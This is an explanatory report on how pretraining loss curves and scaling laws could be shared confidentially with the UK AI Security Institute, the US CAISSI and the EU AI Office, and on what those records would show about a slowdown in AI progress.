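# Confidential sharing of pretraining loss curves with government AI testing institutes

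## Pretraining loss, scaling laws and the three government bodies

A pretraining loss curve records how a language model's prediction error falls as its developer uses more computing power to train it. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep these records for their own use and rarely publish them for their largest models. Under confidential sharing, a developer would give the records to a government testing institute, which would check and analyse them, and the public would learn the result without seeing the underlying numbers. As of late 2026, no public agreement between a developer and a government mentions loss curves, so the arrangement is still hypothetical.

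Pretraining loss curves are wanted because people disagree about whether the largest training runs still bring as much improvement as expected from smaller ones. Three public bodies could plausibly receive the records: the UK AI Security Institute, the US testing centre in the Commerce Department, and the European Commission's AI Office.

### How developers measure loss

A language model works on short pieces of text called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), then turns the pretrained model into a usable product.

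The loss at one position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text runs "She poured the tea into the" and the next token is "cup". If the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln(0.25) = 1.39 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A probability of 0.5 would have cost 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 would have cost 4.61. Complete certainty in the right token costs nothing. Developers plot the average of this quantity over a great many tokens:

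L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. An average loss of 1.39 nats per token corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about four equally likely tokens, because e^1.39 ≈ 4.

A model can memorise text that is repeated many times in its training data, which would lower its loss on that text without making it better at predicting new text. Developers therefore keep some text out of the training data and measure the loss on it, called the held-out loss. Two held-out losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. The text matters because some kinds, such as computer code, tend to be more predictable than others, such as conversation. Tokens matter because a model that uses longer ones makes fewer and harder predictions, so its loss per token can be higher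 even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well.

### The training curve and the loss-versus-compute curve

"Loss curve" can refer to two graphs. A training curve shows one model's loss over the course of a single training run. The loss drops steeply at first, as the model picks up common words and basic grammar, and then declines slowly for the rest of the run. A loss-versus-compute curve plots the final loss of several models against the compute used to train each one, with one point per finished run. Compute is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs).

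A flattening training curve is weak evidence of a slowdown, because nearly every training curve flattens. The curve's shape also depends on choices the developer makes in advance, most importantly the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the model's internal values. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which causes an extra drop in loss. A run that seems stuck halfway may not have reached that stage. For the same reason, nobody can read the loss-versus-compute curve off one long run. A model halfway through a run of 10^25 FLOP will usually have a higher loss than a model that has finished a run planned at half that size.

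A claim that progress is slowing is a prediction about the next, larger run, so only a comparison between finished runs can test it. The training curve still helps, because it can show that a run ended early or became unstable.

The comparison can mislead in two ways. A developer may train a small model on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the money, because a small model is cheaper to run for customers. Its point will then sit above the curve even though there has been no slowdown. Improvements in method can hide a real slowdown. If each new generation of models has a better design as well as more compute, the points may keep falling at a steady rate while the return on compute alone gets worse. Developers avoid both problems with a scaling ladder, a series of smaller runs that share a large run's recipe and are used to predict its result.

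### Why each tenfold rise in compute buys less

When a developer trains such a series with care, the final losses tend to lie close to a smooth curve. A common formula for it, known as a scaling law, is

L(C) = E + kC^(−a)

L(C) is the held-out loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, the lower limit that the formula approaches as compute grows. It stands for the part of text that no model could predict, such as the digits of a stranger's telephone number. The second term, kC^(−a), is the part of the loss that more compute can remove. The constant k sets the size of that part and depends on the unit used for C, while the exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks. E can't be observed directly, so it is estimated along with k and a by fitting the formula to measured losses.

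Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the removable part by 10^(−a), whatever the starting point. The fall in loss from C to 10C is therefore

kC^(−a) × (1 − 10^(−a))

The bracket is constant and the factor in front of it shrinks as C grows, so each tenfold increase in C lowers the loss by less than the one before. The table illustrates this with invented numbers: E is 1.70 nats, a is 0.1, and k is set so that the removable part equals 1 nat at 10^22 FLOP.

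| Compute (FLOP) | Removable part (nats) | Loss (nats per token) | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.000 | 2.700 | – |
| 10^23 | 0.794 | 2.494 | 0.206 |
| 10^24 | 0.631 | 2.331 | 0.163 |
| 10^25 | 0.501 | 2.201 | 0.130 |
| 10^26 | 0.398 | 2.098 | 0.103 |

The formula holds exactly in every row, but loss falls only half as much in the last step as in the first, and the last step uses a thousand times as much additional compute. The reduction in loss per FLOP is therefore about one two-thousandth of that in the first step.

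Under the law, a curve of loss against compute should therefore flatten. To look for a departure from the law, an analyst subtracts the estimated E from each loss and plots the remainder against compute, with both axes logarithmic. Points that follow the law form a straight line with slope −a, and a real departure shows up as points above the line. The method depends on an accurate estimate of E, because an estimate that is too low can make healthy runs appear to level off.

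### Three meanings of "slowdown"

Public argument about a slowdown in AI runs together at least three different claims, and loss records bear on them unequally.

One claim is that loss falls less than the scaling law predicts. In the example, the ladder predicts a loss of 2.10 at 10^26 FLOP. If the finished run comes in at 2.15, the loss shortfall is about 0.05 nats. By the same formula, a run of only about 3 × 10^25 FLOP should have reached 2.15, so roughly two-thirds of the compute brought no benefit. The cause may be specific to one run, such as a software error, a badly chosen learning rate or too much repeated text. The shortfall may also recur in run after run, which would be better evidence that the law has stopped holding at that scale. Loss records provide direct evidence about this claim, provided that they include the prediction the developer made beforehand.

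People may instead mean that the law holds but the gains no longer repay their cost. If the run at 10^25 FLOP cost $100 million and the price of computing stays the same, the run at 10^26 costs $1 billion and lowers the loss by 0.10 nats. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what customers will pay for the better model and on what the same money would achieve elsewhere, for example in post-training. A smaller fall in loss may not mean a smaller gain in value, since the remaining improvements may include difficult predictions that customers care about. A developer could reasonably stop enlarging its pretraining runs even if its losses still follow the scaling law. Judging whether the gains repay their cost would require the developer's costs and revenues as well as its loss records.

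The claim most users would recognise is that loss keeps falling as predicted but models stop getting better at useful work. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of them unremarkable, whereas the success of a proof or a computer program may depend on a few. The average can improve through thousands of slightly better predictions of ordinary prose, while predictions of those few tokens get no better. The loss records would then look normal, and only tests of ability would show the problem. Such tests can mislead too, because scores level off as models approach full marks, even if the underlying ability is still improving.

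Evidence can support one of these claims and count against another. A developer with a loss shortfall may still release a much more capable model if better post-training makes up the difference. An institute that reported "no slowdown" based on loss records alone would have addressed only the claim about the scaling law.

### Why outsiders cannot settle the matter

People outside the companies have to rely on released models, published test scores, prices, and estimates of compute based on evidence such as chip purchases and the power supply of data centres. If a new model barely improves on the last one, the cause could be a higher loss than forecast, a decision to train a smaller and cheaper model, a fall in loss that did not improve the model's abilities, or poor post-training. An impressive release is equally hard to interpret, because post-training may have compensated for a disappointing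 pretraining run. If a run goes so badly that the developer never releases the model, outsiders may not learn that it took place. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that training produces), anyone can measure the loss on a text of their choice, but they still lack the developer's earlier forecast and can seldom be sure that the text was absent from the training data. Outsiders usually cannot measure the loss of closed models, and post-training has in any case altered the finished product's probabilities. Company statements are not a reliable substitute, because a company has a reason to deny a slowdown when it is raising money and may have a reason to suggest one when it faces new regulation, and nobody else can check either statement without the figures.

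### The three government bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham divided that department's work among others. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that AISI has no regulatory powers of its own. Its influence comes from its expertise and its position in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

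Burnham's appearance before a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 showed both AISI's influence and its limit. He told them that AISI believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI is therefore already advising ministers on the pace of progress, to which loss records would be relevant. But the prime minister had no order to give the companies on AISI's behalf. He asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

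AISI is much larger than its US counterpart. Transformer reports that it has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two funding ratios differ mainly because they count US funding differently. The Associated Press uses the centre's regular allocation of $10 million a year. Transformer uses about $15 million a year because it adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

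The US centre has changed its name twice. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Carvao (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

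The exact day of the second name change is not on public record. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's long-standing topic page on AI, had its new title by the next day. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the name CAISSI on 12 October. If the renaming followed from the order, as seems likely, it happened between 29 September and 12 October.

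CAISSI cannot compel developers to act. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Studying loss records fits that focus poorly. It would fit better under another listed task, assessing the capabilities of American and rival systems and the state of international competition. The centre has worked with companies confidentially before, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

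CAISI's position in government is less secure than AISI's. No statute defines its role. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write the centre into law. Transformer adds that the bill would raise its funding to $20 million. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November the head of NIST was acting director, and the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders now report informally to a White House office, and CNA relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, a developer that gave CAISI confidential data in late 2026 could not be sure which part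 of the US government would hold it.

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, which created it by a decision of January 2024. It is not a separate legal entity, so its powers are formally the Commission's, and the Commission's budget funds it. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. Fewer are available for work on loss records, because the office also funds research, promotes the use of AI and coordinates policy among member states. Unlike AISI and CAISSI, it has legal authority. Under the EU AI Act of 2024 it supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from their developers and fine those that refuse.

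## What developers share with these bodies now, and what has been proposed

AISI and CAISI mainly receive access to models, usually shortly before release, while the AI Office also receives documents about them. None of the public texts behind these arrangements mentions loss curves, but several are broad enough to cover them if a developer agreed to share them or, in Europe, if the Commission could justify requesting them. The lack of any public mention is weaker evidence that loss curves are excluded in the United States than elsewhere, because the White House has kept its current framework for reviewing new models secret.

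### Testing agreements in the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US centre in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The centre gained access to the companies' major new models before and after public release, and the parties agreed to research jointly how to test them. The Trump administration kept these partnerships but renegotiated their terms. NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that the new terms reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American developer of frontier models (the most capable ones) was now taking part. Meta, which also trains large models, was not among the five companies.

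According to NIST, developers frequently provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Finished products tend to refuse dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do. Experts from other agencies may join the tests, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. If loss records were shared on the same terms, other agencies could see them too.

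CAISSI can do most of its present work without training records. For example, the data company Scale AI released a test called DualChem in October 2026, the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, with the best reaching roughly 67%. To test a new model, someone only has to ask it the questions and mark the answers.

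Testers with access to a model could get one number relevant to a slowdown, the model's loss on a text of their own. They can calculate it if the developer lets them see the probability that the model gives to each token. But post-training changes those probabilities, and removing the model's safeguards does not reverse this. Even with the pretrained version, testers would have a single loss value and no forecast to compare it with.

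NIST's announcement doesn't mention training records, but its wording is broad enough that it could include them. The agreements cover information-sharing and "other research", and NIST says the drafters kept them flexible to respond to advances in AI. A company could probably share its loss records as a research project under its existing agreement.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

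In spring 2026, the day before NIST's announcement, news outlets reported that the US administration was considering mandatory review of models before release, and gave Anthropic's Mythos model as the reason, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump then withdrew a draft order amid concern that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order he signed on 2 June made participation voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement.

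The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a framework for "covered frontier models", a term it left undefined. A classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks decides which models count, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the designation. Under the framework a developer may do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered;
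- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", meaning organisations that receive it early;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release. Even so, pretraining will normally have finished by then. Of the three options, only the consultation on a model under development could happen during training. A loss forecast might help at that stage, because it gives a rough idea of how capable the finished model will be. It would be a poor guide to cyber ability in particular, which depends heavily on post-training and on a small part of what the model has learned.

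Both law firms' summaries of the order describe access to models but don't mention training records. That access is subject to terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and permitted use, which the agencies were to settle in the framework. Those terms would matter just as much for loss records.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials told a handful of companies they would not publish the framework. Semafor's sources said that companies that weren't briefed might stay out of the scheme because they knew too little about it. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government has since withheld it from a campaign group that sued for it, a case covered in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model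 release* (2026).

The lawsuit did produce an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, almost all emails, officials told AI companies which trusted partners had clearance to use a covered model before release. The earliest is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were already running such a process while they were writing its rules. The index describes the framework only by its title, so it doesn't show whether the framework mentions training records.

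It is also uncertain how much of this material would reach CAISSI. CNA reports that the centre has a role in the framework, but the order assigned the main design work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. A developer that submitted loss records through the framework might deal mainly with security officials, whose interest in a slowdown would be incidental.

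### Voluntary access in the United Kingdom

AISI depends on goodwill to test models. In a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, its director, Henry de Zoete, credited the institute's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test the models that mark large jumps in capability. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

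Two written arrangements go somewhat further than testing. OpenAI signed a memorandum with the British government in July 2025 that provides for sharing technical information with AISI about capabilities and security risks. Google DeepMind announced a research partnership in December 2025 in which it offered AISI access to its models, data and ideas. Loss records are both technical information and data, so either arrangement could cover them, but neither company has publicly promised to include them.

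AISI's access became less secure in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models until the US government had tested them. Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said the reason was that the developers are American companies, and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it for now.

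Accounts differ on how much this changed. Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, presents the request as a new US policy, whereas the US official described an existing one. AISI's early test of Astra is consistent with either account, since the US agencies may have finished with the model first. British officials played down the effect and said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the news as a refusal, which would mean that AISI would not test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

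A delay in sharing loss records would do much less harm than a refusal. A wait of several weeks may make testing pointless if the aim is to find dangerous abilities before the public can use a model. But an analyst looking for a slowdown compares runs that finished over several years, and loses little if the latest record arrives late. If the US government only wants to go first, AISI could still assemble a useful set of loss records.

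A refusal would be more serious. The request covers models but not records, as the press has described it. But a company that is withholding a model at the White House's request is unlikely to send AISI that model's loss record, since the record would give a foreign government early evidence of how good the model is. The administration has gone further than a request before. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, it barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. AISI might have more success if it first asked for the records of models already on sale.

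At the end of the year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that followed a meeting with King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December). General principles may make companies more willing to cooperate, but AISI would still have to agree with each developer on what data to hand over and on what terms.

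### Legal powers in the European Union

The EU AI Act applies to developers that place a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its developer. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan the compute for a large run in advance, so the notice may arrive while the model is still in training.

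Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the technical documentation that every developer has to keep, and any additional information necessary for assessing whether the developer complies with the Act. The documentation includes the compute and time used for training but not the loss. The Commission has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer that answers falsely. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, where they can discuss what information exists and what the office needs.

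A loss-versus-compute curve needs the compute and final loss of each run. The AI Office can already obtain the compute figure, but to get the loss it would have to use the clause on additional information, which covers information needed to assess compliance. If a developer argued in its risk assessment that a new model would be only slightly more capable than the last, the office could reasonably ask for the loss forecast and the final loss to check that claim. It would be harder to justify asking every large developer for these figures to find out whether pretraining as a whole is slowing down, because a disappointing training run does not breach the Act.

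Article 91 offers one way around this difficulty. The Commission may also request information at the request of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, if the panel needs it for its own work. That work includes warning of systemic risks and helping to develop methods for evaluating what models can do. The panel could argue that loss data help it to judge how quickly capabilities will grow. It would have to substantiate its request, and the request would have to be proportionate, which favours asking for a few final losses rather than complete training logs. No court has ruled on the scope of this power.

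Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The office could use this access to measure a model's loss on the office's own texts, with the same limitations that CAISI would face. Source code might show how the developer set up a training run, but not how the run went, because developers store those results separately in logs.

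Developers also send the AI Office reports under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in full, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory that brings a model with systemic risk to market gives the office a model report. The report describes how the model was developed, including its training method and data, what risks the company found, how it tested for them and why it considers them acceptable.

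One passage of the Code comes closer to covering loss curves than anything in the British or US texts. In the report, a developer should tell the AI Office about developments that could materially change the general picture of systemic risk. The Code's examples include a description of scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving a model's capabilities. A developer might, for instance, have found a reliable relationship between the compute it spends on reinforcement learning and the model's scores in mathematics. This example covers only findings that point to improvements, so a company whose pretraining losses had begun to exceed the forecast could leave that out. The office also could not check a scaling law's fit from a description alone, because it would need the underlying measurements.

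The Act's duties also apply only to models on the market, so a developer that abandons a large run because of poor results and never releases the model generally doesn't have to report it to the AI Office. Such runs would be some of the most informative about a slowdown. If the office saw only the losses of released models, its sample would be skewed towards runs that had gone well.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

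In September 2026, American developers made two sets of promises that would give outsiders more access to their training runs, but neither set would give records of those runs to a government body.

Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, a practice its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. If a company opened its training logs to these evaluators, they could record the predicted loss before a run began and compare it with the result, even for runs the company later abandoned. But working in a company's offices does not in itself give an evaluator the right to read its pretraining logs, which few of its own employees may be able to open. The evaluator would need written permission to inspect the logs and separate permission to tell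 AISI or CAISI what they contained.

At the end of the month, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training as well as after release. They also agreed to hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the monitoring was "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

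An auditor might well come across loss records during that work. If a company uses the loss to decide when to test a model for new abilities, the auditor would have to examine those records to judge whether the procedure works. But the auditor's task is to check the controls, so a run with a large loss shortfall would pass the audit as long as the company had noticed it and followed its own rules.

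The findings go to an independent committee of the company's board, and the accord gives CAISSI no right to see them. The accord also sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company chooses its own, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors who both measured loss might use different texts and produce figures that could not be compared. The companies have promised to meet and set common standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on a shared measure.

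### Earlier reporting schemes

The United States briefly made reporting compulsory. Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any current or planned training of a model above 10^26 FLOP. They also had to report how they protected the training process from interference, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports quarterly. The requirement ended when Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recounts.

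The order did not require companies to report loss data, but its wording on training activities was broad, and it applied to a run from the planning stage onwards, whether or not the company later released the model. In that respect it would have been a better basis for studying a slowdown than the EU AI Act, which largely does not cover failed runs.

A few months before Biden's order, Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone proposed something similar for Britain in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023). They wanted developers to report to the government on their foundation models (large models that can serve as the basis for many products). They were concerned that ministers were trying to make policy on a technology about which the companies knew far more than the state. That argument applies especially to loss records, because outsiders cannot reconstruct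 them from a released product.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Noam Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society. The reports would help developers manage risks and help officials write better rules. An unexpectedly low loss might count as safety-critical, since it could be a sign that a model will have abilities nobody had prepared for. An unexpectedly high loss would be less likely to qualify, even though it would reveal a slowdown.

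Sixteen companies accepted a general principle of confidential disclosure when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In Commitment VII they agreed to be publicly open about how they carry out their other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. In those cases they should still share the details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate.

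This is the nearest thing to a promise that AISI or CAISSI could cite when requesting loss records, but it is weak. It covers information about how companies assess and manage risk, so it would include a loss record only if the company used the record for that purpose, for instance to decide when a model needed testing. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the decision with the company. The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States, so AISI would have to rely on being another trusted actor.

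Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, works out what Commitment VII could mean in practice. Before a large run, a developer would tell the public or a trusted government:

- when training should begin and end, and how much compute it will use;
- what the pretraining data contain, for example whether they include biological sequences;
- how capable the developer expects the model to be, and whether it may reach a risk threshold;
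- how the developer will monitor progress, capabilities and risks during the run;
- where the computing clusters are, who owns them, how large they are and what powers them;
- what physical, personnel and computer security protects the run;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Belfield's list does not include loss, but part of his reasoning depends on the same scaling laws. He suggests that a government compare a training run's planned duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability, which those laws imply should be in proportion to one another. If a company reported a huge run but predicted only a small gain in capability, officials would have reason to ask more questions.

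A loss forecast would make this comparison more exact. Developers describe expected capability in broad terms, such as their own safety levels, which companies may define differently. A predicted held-out loss is a number the government could compare with the actual loss when the run ended. A developer would have to add the predicted loss and its margin of error to the information it gave before training, and the actual loss to what it gave afterwards. Belfield also asks how a company will monitor its progress during training. For most developers an honest answer would mention the loss, so the government would at least learn what records existed.

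Belfield argues that such reports would be little burden, because companies already hold all the information and writing it down would cost very little compared with the run. This holds for final losses and forecasts, which developers produce for their own planning. It is less convincing if a government wants every company to measure loss on a common text, because that would be new work. He takes more seriously the concern companies may have that competitors could infer release dates, performance or costs. He would have governments weigh that harm against the public benefit for each item and, where the harm is too great, have the company give the full information only to a trusted government. He adds that sharing secrets with a government, rather than with competitors, should not raise problems under competition law.

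In 2025 Belfield also thought a forthcoming British bill on frontier AI might include reporting requirements. The government's September 2026 update on its AI policy listed no such bill. The table shows the arrangements under which each of the three bodies could now receive material from developers.

| Body and arrangement | Legal basis | Material shared | Mention of loss data |
|---|---|---|---|
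| AISI: testing and research partnerships | None; voluntary access and memoranda | Models before release; some technical information | None in public descriptions |
| CAISSI: testing agreements | Voluntary agreements | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | None in NIST's announcement |
| CAISSI and other US agencies: framework for covered models | Executive order of 2 June 2026; participation is voluntary | Access to models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None in the law firms' summaries of the order; the framework is secret |
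| AI Office: requests and evaluations | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documentation, additional information needed to assess compliance, access to models and source code | None; Article 91 could cover loss data relevant to compliance |
| AI Office: model reports | Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Descriptions of training, tests, risks and safeguards | None; one example refers to scaling laws |

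## Choosing the data to request and weighing what it reveals

An institute could ask a developer for loss data at four levels of detail: a written statement that a large run met its forecast, the fitted coefficients of a scaling law with their error ranges, a table of runs, or full training logs with saved copies of the model. More detail allows stronger tests but does the developer more harm if it leaks. The best compromise for detecting a slowdown is probably a table of runs and a forecast that the developer gives the institute before the large run starts.

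### Statements and fitted coefficients

An analyst can't test a statement that a run met its forecast, because it leaves out the forecast, the result and the margin of error that the developer counted as success. Company leaders made similar public statements without supporting data in late 2024, when reports suggested that larger models were bringing smaller gains. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Altman said "There is no wall" and Amodei said that Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off. A signed statement to a government would carry more weight because a company risks more by misleading officials, but the officials still couldn't detect an honest mistake.

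Fitted coefficients let an analyst calculate the loss that a run of any size should reach. Developers often use a version of the scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. An analyst who has only the five coefficients cannot tell how well the formula fits the training runs used to estimate them.

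The best-known set of coefficients, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in their 2022 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues noticed that the error ranges were implausibly narrow. They would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the study probably had fewer than 500. But finding the correct values required data from the runs themselves, so Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of them from the coloured dots in a published chart. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Its coefficients implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones implied about 20.

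The Chinchilla paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, that raises the predicted loss by about 0.04 nats, nearly as much as the 0.05-nat shortfall in the earlier example. Rounding in this direction would favour the developer, because a forecast that is too high hides a shortfall.

Coefficients can be unreliable even when the developer makes no mistake. If every model in a scaling ladder has the same number of tokens per parameter, N and D rise together. When α and β are also similar, the size term and the data term shrink in almost the same way, and the fit cannot separate them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that the problem worsens rapidly as α and β get closer. The formula may then predict poorly for a large model with a different tokens-per-parameter ratio, and an analyst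 would need the individual runs to see why.

### The table of runs

A run table has one row for each training run. The table below uses invented data and continues the earlier example, in which the scaling law predicts a loss of 2.10 nats per token at 10^26 FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Held-out loss (nats per token) | Tokenizer | Learning rate lowered by the end | Data mixture | Stopped or restarted |
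|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 10^23 | 2.49 | A | Yes | v1 | No |
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 10^24 | 2.33 | A | Yes | v1 | No |
| 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 10^25 | 2.20 | A | Yes | v1 | No |
| 913 billion | 18 trillion | 10^26 | 1.95 | B | Yes | v1 | Restarted once |

The largest run fell short of its forecast. Its loss appears 0.15 nats lower than forecast only because the developer changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

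**Parameters and tokens.** The loss depends on how the developer divides its compute between model size and text. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and 2.03 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, which uses the same compute. If the table listed only compute and loss, the smaller model's extra 0.06 nats would look like a shortfall. The developer should also say how many of the tokens are repeats, because a model learns less from text it has already seen.

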